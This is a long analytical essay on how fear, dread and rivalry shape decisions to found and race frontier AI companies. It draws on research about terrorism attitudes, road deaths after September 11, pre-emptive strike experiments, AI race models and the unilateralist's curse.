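A person can also believe that a danger is serious without feeling very afraid of it. In *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) measured the belief and the feeling separately in telephone interviews with 1,549 American adults between October 2001 and March 2002. They measured *perceived threat* mainly by asking how concerned people were about another attack on the country, and *anxiety* by asking how often people had felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened.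 About 86% were very or somewhat concerned about another attack, but fewer than a third had felt scared even sometimes. The two measures had a correlation of 0.57 but predicted opposite opinions on military action.

The table shows how the probability of supporting a policy changed as each reaction went from low to high, with the other reaction and people's backgrounds held constant.

| Policy | Perceived threat | Anxiety |
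|---|---|---|
| Military action in Afghanistan | +21 points | −14 points |
| America taking a leading role in the world | +24 points | −14 points |
| Surveillance of Arabs and Arab-Americans | +23 points | +1 point |
| Greater restrictions on visas | +19 points | −5 points |

Anxiety's effect on attitudes toward surveillance and visa policies was too small to distinguish from zero. Huddy and colleagues had expected this because they reasoned that anxious people oppose policies that might endanger them, such as a war that provokes further attacks, and that most Americans did not feel endangered by surveillance of other people.

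The survey measured opinions at one point in time, so it can't show that threat or anxiety caused them. The war itself might have made its opponents more anxious. To check this, the researchers asked some of the same people about their feelings again in October 2002, this time without mentioning the American response. People who were more anxious about terrorists were still more likely to oppose a war in Iraq.

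If the pattern carries over to AI, founders who think the danger is high but feel little anxiety would be the most likely to favour bold countermeasures. Many people who have discussed AI catastrophe for years may fit that description, since a frightening idea can become familiar without seeming less likely. It is also unclear how dangerous building AI feels to the people doing it. Founding a company brings money and status now, while any catastrophe would come later and affect everyone. If anxiety restrains people mainly when an action seems dangerous to them personally, it may do little to restrain founders.

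Highly anxious people were also 17 points less likely to answer at least three of four factual questions about Afghanistan, Islam and Osama bin Laden correctly, even though anxious people watched slightly more television news. Perceived threat had no reliable effect on knowledge. An anxious founder might be more careful but less able to work out which course is safer.

More recent research has linked shifts in public opinion more to anger than to fear. In *An Anger-Based Framework for Understanding Terrorism-Driven "Shifts to the Right"*, Eadeh and Lambert (2025) ran three experiments with more than 2,000 people to test which emotion moves people towards conservative policies after terrorism. In one, participants read either a news story about a terrorist attack or an article about food intolerance, and then rated a politician who favoured a military or a diplomatic approach. Anger was the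 main emotion behind the shift in all three experiments, according to *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs*, an account from Lambert's university, Washington University in St. Louis. Anger about terrorism increased support for aggressive military policies against Islamists but did not change opinions on abortion or big business.

Stantcheva, Algan and colleagues (2025) found that anger influenced people's policy views much more than fear did. Wayne argues in *Terrified or Enraged?* that anger may matter more than fear where terrorism is rare, and designed an experiment with 5,499 Americans to separate the effects of the two.

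These researchers studied what citizens want their governments to do, which is quite different from what founders do with their own companies. But their work suggests that whether an AI scenario has a culprit could matter as much as the size of the disaster. Anger needs someone to blame, such as a foreign government that steals an AI model or a reckless competitor. A story in which well-meaning engineers lose control of their own system is more likely to produce fear. Stories with a culprit could also lead builders to expect an attack, which is a separate reason to act early.

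### Why a danger in one's own hands feels smaller

People do not fear dangers in proportion to how many people they kill. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied this by asking people to rate hazards on qualities such as how controllable they seemed and how many people they could kill at once. Slovic's 1987 review of this research has shaped most later work on dread. Han and colleagues cite it for the finding that people's sense of predictability and control drives how risky they think something is.

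A *dread risk* is a danger that people fear out of proportion to its expected harm, because it could kill many people at once and feels uncontrollable. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) defines it slightly differently, as an unlikely event that kills many people at one point in time. Plane crashes and terrorist attacks are examples. Medical errors are not dread risks, because they kill people one at a time. Few people avoid hospitals because of them, although Gigerenzer cites an estimate that preventable errors kill between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals.

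One explanation for why people who dread flying will happily drive is that they have more control in a car. A driver can brake, slow down or take another road, while an airline passenger can do nothing about a hijacker. Gigerenzer thinks this is only part of the explanation, because a car passenger also has little control and typically feels little fear. He also considers whether evolution prepared people to avoid events that could kill much of a small group at once, or, more simply, whether most people do not know the statistics. None of these explanations seems sufficient to him alone.

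Founders have some control over their own company's AI, much as drivers do over their cars, but they have as little control over other companies' AI as airline passengers have over the plane. If control reduces dread, a founder will find the same technology less frightening in their own laboratory than in a rival's. Building it themselves could then seem safer than leaving it to the rival, even if the two companies were equally careful.

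AI catastrophe may not be a dread risk. Gigerenzer's definition requires the event to be unlikely, and several AI leaders put the probability at 10% or more. The other definition requires the fear to exceed the expected harm, which nobody knows. Someone who fears a 25% chance of disaster for humanity is not obviously overreacting. The psychology of dread can explain why one danger gets more attention than another, but it can't establish that this danger is small.

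### The roads after September 11

The best-known evidence that fear can lead people into greater danger comes from American road deaths after the September 11 attacks. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), Gigerenzer proposed that some Americans died in crashes because they drove instead of flying. He found 353 more road deaths in the last three months of 2001 than the average for the same months in the previous five years, according to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*. That was more than the number of people who died on the four hijacked planes.

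Driving a long distance is much more dangerous than flying it. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. The drive between those cities is about 3,000 miles, so it would be roughly 250 times as dangerous as the flight. Terrorism would have had to make flying about 250 times as dangerous as usual before driving that route became safer.

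In 2006 Gigerenzer extended the analysis to the twelve months after September 2001. Airline travel had fallen by 20% in October compared with a year earlier, and was still down by 12% in December. Driving had been growing by 0.9% a year before the attacks, and grew by about 3% a year afterwards. The rise was sharpest at first on rural interstate highways, where people make long journeys. It reached 5.2% there in the last three months of 2001, and had disappeared a year later. Fatal crashes exceeded the 1996 to 2000 average in each of the twelve months, then returned to normal. Gigerenzer estimated that 1,595 people had died on the road while trying to avoid the risk of flying, about six times the number of passengers on the four planes.

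Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan, at the University of Michigan, found a larger increase in road deaths after 9/11 but doubted the explanation that people had driven instead of flying. They projected expected deaths from trends earlier in 2000 and 2001 instead of using a five-year average. This gave 1,018 extra deaths in the last three months of 2001, or 9% more than expected, according to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004). Local roads accounted for 45% of the increase. On rural interstates, the obvious substitute for a flight, travel rose by 4% more than expected and deaths by only 1%. Pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share of the extra deaths, and few of them were probably travelling between cities. Sivak took this as evidence against a simple shift from planes to interstate highways.

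The estimates for the same three months, 353 and 1,018, differ so much because they depend on a guess about what would have happened without the attacks. That guess is easier to make for road deaths, which follow a steady seasonal pattern, than for AI.

Kuss objected to the inference itself in a reply that added the question "An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?" to Gigerenzer's title. The *ecological fallacy* is drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole population. National statistics can show that people flew less, drove more and died more often on the road, but not that the people who died were the ones who had given up flying. Researchers would have to look into the individual deaths to establish that. Gigerenzer acknowledged in 2006 that a study of this type cannot rule out every other explanation.

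In 2009 Su and colleagues also disputed that the September 11 attacks had increased driving, as Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) recount in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*. Driving in the United States had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970, so growth of 2.9% after the attacks was to be expected. Su and colleagues found a significant rise in traffic deaths only in the north-east, near the attacks, where citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs had also risen. They suggested that stress had made people drive badly. If so, the attacks still led to the deaths, but not because people had chosen the greater danger of driving over the smaller danger of flying.

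Gigerenzer and a colleague responded in 2012 by analyzing each state separately. In the last three months of 2001, monthly driving rose by 27.2 miles per inhabitant over the previous year, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the five years before. If stress near New York were the main cause, driving and deaths should have depended mostly on how close a state was to the city. Closeness had some effect on driving, but driving increased most where people had more opportunity to drive, in states with more highway miles or more cars per inhabitant. Deaths rose where driving rose, regardless of distance from New York.

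This makes substitution more plausible but doesn't prove it, because the comparison is between states, not travellers. Ayton and colleagues also note that new security checks had made flying less convenient, so some people may have driven to avoid the queues. It seems likely that some travellers died on the road because fear kept them from flying, but the number is uncertain. The figure of 1,595 is best read as an estimate of the extra road deaths, an unknown share of which were due to people who drove instead of flying.

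Bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people in March 2004, and Spaniards travelled less by train for about two months. But López-Rousseau's *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (2005) found that they did not switch to driving. Road traffic and road deaths both fell. Possible reasons include Spain's weaker car culture, its better public transport, and its long experience of terrorism.

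Ayton and colleagues found that some people in London switched from the underground to bicycles after bombs on three underground trains and a bus killed 52 people in July 2005. Few people drive to work in central London, but many can cycle. Over the nine months after the attacks, underground journeys were 7.1% below the number expected from earlier trends and bicycle journeys were 10.6% above it. In the second half of 2005, cyclists suffered 214 more casualties than expected, an increase of 15.4%, while casualties from car accidents did not rise. London had already lived through decades of bombings, so experience of terrorism is probably not enough to prevent people from switching to a more dangerous way of travelling.

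### From driving to building AI

A traveller who drives instead of flying is substituting one risk for another, as is the builder who chooses a 15% chance of catastrophe over a 30% one. Both are trying to be careful, though an outside observer would see them accept more risk. The traveller misjudged which danger was greater, and the builder may have too.

How people respond to fear probably depends on opportunity in AI too. The same fear produced extra driving where people had cars and highways, extra cycling in London, and neither in Madrid. A frightened person with no money or technical skill cannot train a frontier model, but might join a protest, write to a politician or worry. A wealthy investor or leading researcher could found a company, so a scenario could turn a few people into builders even if it made almost everyone else more cautious. An average across ordinary readers, such as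 the one in the fear experiments, would not show this.

Founders may also feel in control, as drivers did. Drivers could see the road and trusted their own abilities, and founders can inspect their own systems and choose their own safety rules. Some of this control is real. A careful driver has fewer accidents than a drunk one but still faces more danger on a long journey than an airline passenger. Similarly, a founder's safety measures might be excellent and still leave more danger than staying out would.

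Travellers who drove because they feared hijackings avoided that danger, but someone who starts an AI company because they fear rivals' AI is still exposed to it and adds a new source of danger. The new company can reduce the overall danger only if it makes rivals' systems safer or helps the world withstand their failures.

That difference also gives builders a defence that the drivers did not have. Driving did not make aviation safer, but an AI company might discover safety methods that others adopt, or show that careful development can succeed commercially. If it does enough of this, building could be the safer course for everybody. Evidence from road deaths is irrelevant to whether an AI company can do so.

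Drivers could also have looked up the odds, since decades of data existed on flights and cars. The main unknown was whether the attacks would continue. Ayton and colleagues point out that switching to a riskier form of transport looks foolish partly because we know how things turned out. Someone tried to blow up an American airliner 14 weeks after September 11, and four more bombers tried to attack London two weeks after the July attacks. All of these attempts failed, but if many had succeeded, avoiding planes or trains might have been sensible. A founder has no comparable statistics for p or q, which makes it harder to call the decision to build a mistake, and harder for the founder to notice if it is one.

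People dread plane crashes and treat car crashes as ordinary, which is why some of them could switch from flying to driving without feeling that they were taking a risk. In AI, the two dangers are more alike. A developer who builds a powerful AI for fear that a rival will lose control of one is creating a similar danger. Someone who dreads such systems in general should dread both, and may well decide against building. Founders are more likely to swap one risk for the other when their fear is about who has the technology, or when they think of their company's work as ordinary engineering.

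Drivers mostly risk the lives of people in the car and others on the road, whereas a frontier developer would be accepting a risk on behalf of everyone alive. Institutions are therefore a useful comparison, as well as travellers. Ayton and colleagues cite an estimate that extra American spending on homeland security after 2001 cost between $64 million and $600 million for each life saved, while regulators usually aim for between $1 million and $10 million. Organisations with professional analysts can evidently spend far too much on protection against a dreaded event. However, these figures measure only wasted money, not whether the spending created new dangers.

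Travellers could also change their minds easily. American driving had returned to its usual growth about a year after the attacks, presumably once the memory had faded. By then, a founder who started a company out of fear will have employees, investors and a model in training, and so will have reasons to continue even if the fear has passed.

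## Acting first out of fear of a rival

AI companies watch what their rivals do and may be frightened by it, so two companies that would both rather go slowly can each speed up because they expect the other to. This is *pre-emption*, which means acting first, despite the drawbacks, because one expects a rival to act. Travellers who drove instead of flying in the autumn of 2001 did not have this effect, since their driving did not make anyone more likely to hijack a plane.

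### Reciprocal fear

With nuclear war in mind, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two sides that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. The book version (Schelling, 1980) starts with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

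It seems natural that such worries would feed on themselves, so that a small risk of attack grows with every round of second-guessing. Schelling built a model to check. Peace is worth 1 to each side, attacking an unprepared enemy is worth 0.5, being caught unprepared is worth −0.5, and attacking at the same moment is worth 0. Each side also has a known chance, P, of attacking without good reason, perhaps by accident. For the side facing that chance,

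Value of holding back = (1 − P) × 1 − P × 0.5

Value of attacking = (1 − P) × 0.5

The two are equal when P is 50%. If P is lower than that for both sides, neither has a reason to attack in self-defence. Each knows this about the other, so second-guessing adds nothing to the risk of war from accidents. If P is above 50% for even one side, the other attacks to protect itself, the first side anticipates this and attacks too, and war is certain.

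In such a situation, the effect of a frightening story depends on the listener's initial estimate of P. A story that raises it from 45% to 55% starts a war, even though a larger increase, from 10% to 40%, changes nobody's decision.

Schelling could produce a gradual spiral only by changing the assumptions. One way is to let people shoot from nervousness, with each man growing more nervous as he sees the other do so. A spiral can also develop without panic. A country that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly act on weaker radar evidence, which makes it more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and attack. Its enemy then has reason to do the same. Both would be safer if they required stronger evidence, but neither can observe how much the other requires. Schelling suggested that the richer side might even pay to improve its enemy's warning system.

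AI companies make a similar judgement when they decide how much testing a model needs before release. A company that suspects a rival is about to release a model may accept less testing of its own, and outsiders would have difficulty detecting this.

Political scientists call the wider problem the *security dilemma*, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. The classic account is Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Jervis used the dilemma to explain how states with compatible goals can still end up at war. He thought cooperation was more likely when being exploited does little harm, when exploiting others brings little gain, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. It also helps if defence is easier than attack and if others can tell the two apart. Telling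 them apart is hard in AI. A company that trains a powerful model to study its dangers ends up with much the same model as a company that trains one to win, so a nervous rival has to rely on the company's own account of its purpose.

### The button experiments

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, studied this kind of fear with a game played for real money. Two players who knew nothing about each other started with 1,500 yen each and had one minute in which they could press a button. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. The first to press paid 100 yen, and the other player lost 1,000 yen and could no longer press.

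Almost half of the players pressed the button, although nobody could make money by doing so. When only one player in each pair had a working button, one of 26 pressed it. A spiteful player would have pressed in either version, so most of the pressing seems to have come from fear. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a replication by the same researchers, reports that almost everyone who pressed did so within the first second.

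Let r be the chance that the other player presses. A player who is sure of being faster can press and keep 1,400 yen. Waiting is worth 1,500 − 1,000r on average. So pressing pays only if

1,000r > 100, or r > 10%

Pressing is worthwhile when the chance that the rival will press, r, exceeds the cost of pressing divided by the damage it prevents. This threshold is higher for a player who might be too slow. If both players try to press and each is equally likely to be first, the expected payoff from pressing is 1,400 − 450r, and the threshold rises to about 18%.

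Given how people behaved, pressing was the better choice. If half of the other players press, waiting earns 1,000 yen on average and pressing earns 1,175, even for someone of average speed. The fear was justified only because so many people felt it. If everyone had waited, each player would have had 1,500 yen.

Raising the damage from 1,000 yen to 10,000 would lower the threshold for pressing to a 1% chance that the other player will press. A worse scenario can therefore justify acting first against a rival who is less likely to act, as long as acting first prevents the harm.

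The 2017 replication changed the stakes in the other direction. Each of 176 Japanese students held 1,000 yen, and the first to press cost the other 500, which puts the threshold at 20%. Only 19.3% pressed. At that rate, even a player certain of being faster would have averaged slightly more by waiting, about 904 yen against 900. The 34 students who pressed rated their earlier worry that their partner would press first at 5.5 out of 7, against 3.7 for the others. Only five of them said they would be happier with a successful attack than with both players holding back. They answered these questions after playing, though, and may have been making sense of what they had just done. Men were also much more likely to press than women (30% against 5%), a gap that did not appear in the 2013 experiments and that the researchers could not explain.

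Liu, Song and Li (2022) ran a version of the game with 140 Chinese students, reported in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, and got a less clear result. When both players could press the button, 56.5% did, but so did 32.4% of those whose partner had no button. Fear of the partner can't explain why the second group pressed. The instructions may partly explain it, since they described pressing as a way to prevent the other player from causing a loss. The threat still raised the rate by 24 percentage points, and players who reported more fear were more likely to press.

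Afterwards Liu and colleagues let the students play again with an extra blue button, which cost each player 10 coins and prevented any further attack. When both players were armed, 46% pressed the blue button and only 13% pressed the red one, which would have cost the other player 100 coins. Many people who strike first apparently want to remove the threat and would choose a less harmful way to do it. For an AI company, the closest equivalent to the blue button would be a halt that it could verify its rivals were also observing.

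### Groups and nations

Companies and governments decide in groups, which may behave differently from a frightened student alone with a button. Schelling noticed that a committee could produce the gradual spiral even if every member calculated calmly, because members would have different thresholds for acting first, and more of them would favor it as the threat rose.

In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had 399 students play alone or in groups of three that talked for five minutes before deciding whether to attack. About 40% of individuals attacked other individuals, and the rate was much the same when groups faced groups or individuals faced groups. Groups facing a single person attacked about twice as often. These results did not support the researchers' prediction that people would attack more when facing a group, which they based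 on the tendency to think groups are more aggressive than individuals. Mifune and colleagues suggest that the groups had more to lose, since a successful attack cost 400 yen per member, or that they wrongly expected a lone opponent to panic. If the second explanation is right, a large company might be especially quick to act against a small one it thinks is desperate.

Simply dividing people into groups did not make them less likely to attack members of their own group. *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a 2017 study by Simunovic, had predicted that it would. The study sorted students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and the attack rate was 19.3% against both insiders and outsiders.

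Nationality did matter in Gries's *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict*. Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots. Students who already saw relations between the two countries as competitive attacked more.

Peter Gries then tested whether a story could change this, which none of the other button experiments had done. He showed 127 American adults real CNN interviews with experts who described economic ties between the United States and China either favourably or unfavourably. The favourable version reduced attacks on Chinese players but not on Japanese players. The unfavourable version made viewers angrier about China's rise and increased their attacks on Chinese players. This is fairly direct evidence that an account of a rival can make people more willing to strike first, and it gives some reason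 to worry about talk of an AI race with China. The evidence is limited, though, because the interviews were about economics and the viewers were risking only small sums of money.

| Experiment | Threshold if sure of being faster | Players who pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, first experiment | 10% | about 50% |
| Simunovic and colleagues, with groups | 10% | about 30% |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 25% | about 40% |
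| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 20% | 19.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 10% | 56.5% |

The pressing rate does not follow the threshold closely. People in the 2016 experiment pressed twice as often as people in the 2017 one, although they had slightly less reason to. A rehearsal in which they saw themselves win and lose may have made the danger more vivid, but the experiments differed in other ways too. The table safely supports only the conclusion that a sizeable minority, and sometimes half, will pay to strike a stranger who has no good reason to hurt them.

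### Trading safety for speed

The button game has only two choices, but an AI company can also compete by cutting back on precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far rivals would cut them. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

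How much risk a team will take depends partly on its *enmity*, e, which measures how much it minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

In one case, two teams with e = 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and capability can vary as much as safety can. If one team lowers its safety level, s, by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. Winning instead of losing is worth s to that team, so its expected payoff rises by s points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and its AI is now slightly more dangerous in those cases, which lowers its expected payoff by half a point. A team benefits from cutting safety as long as s is above 0.5, so both teams end up at s = 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and neither team can do better by changing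 course alone.

Neither team gains from this. They have the same safety level, so each still wins half the time, as it would if both were perfectly safe.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster, again with capability varying as much as safety:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
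| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is a race in which capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

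Less intuitively, teams in this model are safest when they know nothing about themselves or their rivals. A team without that information behaves like an average team, but one that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. As the middle row shows, knowing about both itself and its rivals sometimes makes a team safer than knowing only about itself.

In the model, fear of a rival can also make teams less careful, while fear of AI itself can make them more careful. Suppose both teams value their own success at 100, a rival's safe success at 50 and a disaster at 0. Enmity is the difference in value between a team's own success and its rival's, divided by the difference between its own success and disaster, so here it is 0.5. If everyone's capability is known, the chance of disaster is 42%. If a story then convinces both teams that a rival's success would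 be worthless to them, perhaps because the rival would use its AI to rule the world, enmity rises to 1 and the chance of disaster to 67%. If the story is instead about AI destroying everyone, and the value of disaster falls to −100, enmity drops to 0.25 and the chance of disaster to 23%.

In Tan's model, fear of the AI itself does not affect when a developer acts, because the rival presses ahead whatever anyone does. A catastrophe would hit both sides equally, so its harm cancels out of the decision and only the prize for winning matters. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, a team can always lower the danger by being more careful itself. Which assumption is more realistic may depend on how far ahead the company is, since a leader's precautions matter more than those of a team that is unlikely to win.

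### How the AI race differs

The players in the button game met once, whereas AI companies can see most of what their rivals release and adjust. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied a race that lasted at least five rounds. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but added to their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. The results did not support the researchers' predictions that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, or that people who generally liked risk would play less safely.

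In an analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so another experiment should check them. These patterns fit the idea that a race can make people take risks without changing their attitude to risk. They also suggest that restraint can spread, since a safe move by one player made the other more likely to switch to safety.

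Repeated contact can even make racing irrational. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of safety, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. Both race when that risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome and they hold back out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Fear of a shared catastrophe could therefore help to end a race, as in Roussel and colleagues' model of two states.

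Communication was also missing from most of these games. Schelling thought that two armed people who could check each other's understanding might reach an informal agreement that neither had a reason to break. The heads of AI companies do talk to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Hassabis said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

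Their model supports his concern about enforcement. Both companies may race until disaster strikes if they take too long to notice that a rival has stopped, or if they think the rival is probably the type that never stops. Quick detection usually helps because companies that see a rival stop can stop in response, but when trust is middling, it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first. Armstrong and colleagues found that information is dangerous because the teams in their older model choose their safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to gamble. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing encourages secrecy, so in practice companies may know less about each other as the race intensifies.

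Profit makes pre-emption harder to recognise in AI development. In the original experiment, pressing the button cost money, and almost nobody did it without a threat. Building AI can make a company rich, so it might build the same system even without a rival. Fear of a competitor, such as OpenAI's early fear of Google, therefore explains a company's speed more convincingly than its existence. A fair test would compare how fast the company moved when it thought it had no rival with how fast it moved after one appeared.

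The first mover in AI may also be a victim of its own act. Suppose that pressing the button carries a chance k of inflicting the full 1,000-yen loss on the person who presses. For someone sure of being faster, the threshold becomes

r > 10% + k

If k, the chance that one's own pressing causes the catastrophe, is 15%, pressing is worthwhile only if the rival's chance of pressing is above 25%. The additional 10% is the loss from pressing as a share of the catastrophe's damage. A worse catastrophe shrinks that share but does not change k. However terrible the scenario, acting first is never worthwhile if one's own act is at least as likely to cause the catastrophe as the rival's.

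Founding an AI company doesn't disable anyone else's button, either. If founding one removes only half of the danger from the rival, the threshold doubles to 50%. A founder who pictures the race as a duel that whoever fires first survives will overlook both corrections and act far too readily.

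## The argument for building a dangerous system as protection

A founder can accept both corrections and still have a case for building. In the founder's voice, it usually consists of four claims:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. Those others would build it less safely.
3. Our joining in removes more danger than it adds.
4. Working at the frontier lets us protect people in ways we otherwise couldn't.

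The claim about joining in restates in words the earlier comparison of p with q, and the other claims are mostly reasons to believe it. A founder may find each of the four obvious, but someone who is 80% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, should be only 41% sure of all four.

### Someone else will build it

Elon Musk said in June 2025 that he had been slow to work on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make *Terminator* real, until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". The remarks appear in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built it with today's methods.

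The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the same excuse in a 1975 essay, later translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). In his example, a scientist who is offered work on chemical weapons admits that the world would be better off without the research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it otherwise. Glover notes that the excuse would also cover a contract killer or a gas chamber guard, because someone else would take those jobs too.

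The general idea is *replaceability*. The effect of taking a job is the difference between what a person would do in it and what the next candidate would do. This matters a great deal to people who choose a career to do good, a choice that MacAskill (2014) discusses.

Glover judges actions by their consequences, so he cannot simply dismiss the excuse. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College lecture notes on the essay, explains that on his view an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. He answers that taking the job usually does make a difference, through its side effects. The scientist could have done something useful instead. Colleagues who respect the scientist may think better of weapons research after the scientist joins, while a refusal on principle would make the field slightly less respectable. A weapons researcher who campaigned against weapons research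 would also look like a hypocrite.

These effects are small for an unknown scientist. Glover allows that someone with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might do better to take the job. He contrasts such people with Bertrand Russell, whose choices attracted wide attention. Founders of AI companies are much more like Russell. When a well-known researcher who has warned about extinction starts a company to build AI, other researchers may conclude that the work is acceptable, and investors may conclude that it is about to succeed.

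The excuse is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the founder's case. A founder who says that someone else would build AI anyway is claiming to be replaceable, while also claiming to be more careful than any replacement. Both can be true, but only if the dangerous part of the company's work would have happened without it and the protective part would not. An ordinary employee can say "someone else will" more plausibly than a founder, because large AI companies have plenty of applicants, while few people can raise the money to start one.

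Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputes that technology is inevitable. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, and this restraint arose largely without an explicit agreement. Progress can also be slow when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

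These cases show that restraint is possible, but AI is harder to restrain than cloning, which never had a large industry behind it. By 2026 several companies in the United States and China were selling advanced AI. The claim that someone will build advanced AI is much stronger now than when the first frontier developers started, partly because of their decision to start. Most of Grace's examples also involve delay rather than a permanent halt. She thinks people wrongly treat delay as worthless unless it lasts forever.

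Grace also uses a game to ask whether a rival's willingness to build is a good reason to build. Two players each decide whether to build. Building lowers a player's own payoff by 1. If anyone builds, there is some chance of a catastrophe in which both players lose 10. If there is no catastrophe and only one player has built, that player takes 10 from the other. The table shows one player's average payoff when the chance of catastrophe is 50%.

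| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Do not build | −10 | 0 |

The best choice here is to match the rival. With the same payoffs, building is always best if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and staying out is always best if it is above 90%. Between those figures, two players will both build if they expect each other to build and both hold back if they expect restraint, so the belief that someone else will build the system can be self-fulfilling.

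As Grace points out, extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of a research project. If each player loses 100 instead of 10 in a catastrophe, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe passes about 8%. But if a rival is sure to build, building is still worthwhile up to a 90% chance, because the game assumes that a second builder adds no danger. So a worse catastrophe makes restraint more attractive only to players who trust each other.

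### The most optimistic builder acts

Suppose five groups each consider starting an AI project that would do 10 units of harm, though none of them knows this. Their honest estimates of the project's value are −22, −15, −11, −4 and +2, which average to the correct value of −10. Four of the groups stay out, but the project still happens because the fifth goes ahead.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this problem its name. The *unilateralist's curse* arises when any one of several well-meaning groups can take a step that affects everyone. Let V be the true value of the step, and let F(x) be the chance that a group's error is no larger than x. A group wrongly goes ahead with a harmful step only if its error is large enough to make V look positive. With N groups making independent errors,

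Chance that at least one group acts = 1 − F(−V)^N

If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the chances are:

| Number of groups | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Nobody in this model is greedy, and no group tends towards optimism. The bias comes entirely from the fact that the highest estimate decides.

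A group can correct for the unilateralist's curse by requiring more than a positive estimate of a project's value before it acts. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more for a case where good and bad projects are equally common and a group's errors are as large as the real differences between projects. With two groups, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. A majority vote works better than these thresholds. Even letting the tallest person decide works nearly as well as the thresholds, because only one estimate then counts.

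In the model, a project has the same value whoever carries it out, but the founder of a safety-minded AI company thinks that AI built by this company would be safer than AI built by others. That belief is also an uncertain estimate, and if five companies each believe that they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. The people who act on such a belief will tend to be those who overrate their own carefulness.

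*Making Sense of the Death Race* similarly reports that some people already worried in 2015 that controlling a superintelligence would be difficult in the way that launching a rocket is, and that none of them founded OpenAI. The curse would predict this, but Yudkowsky and Soares are committed opponents of building superintelligence, so they are hardly neutral witnesses.

They also point out that being safer than rivals can be a low standard. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. An AI company could be twice as careful as every competitor and still pose a risk thousands of times higher than that.

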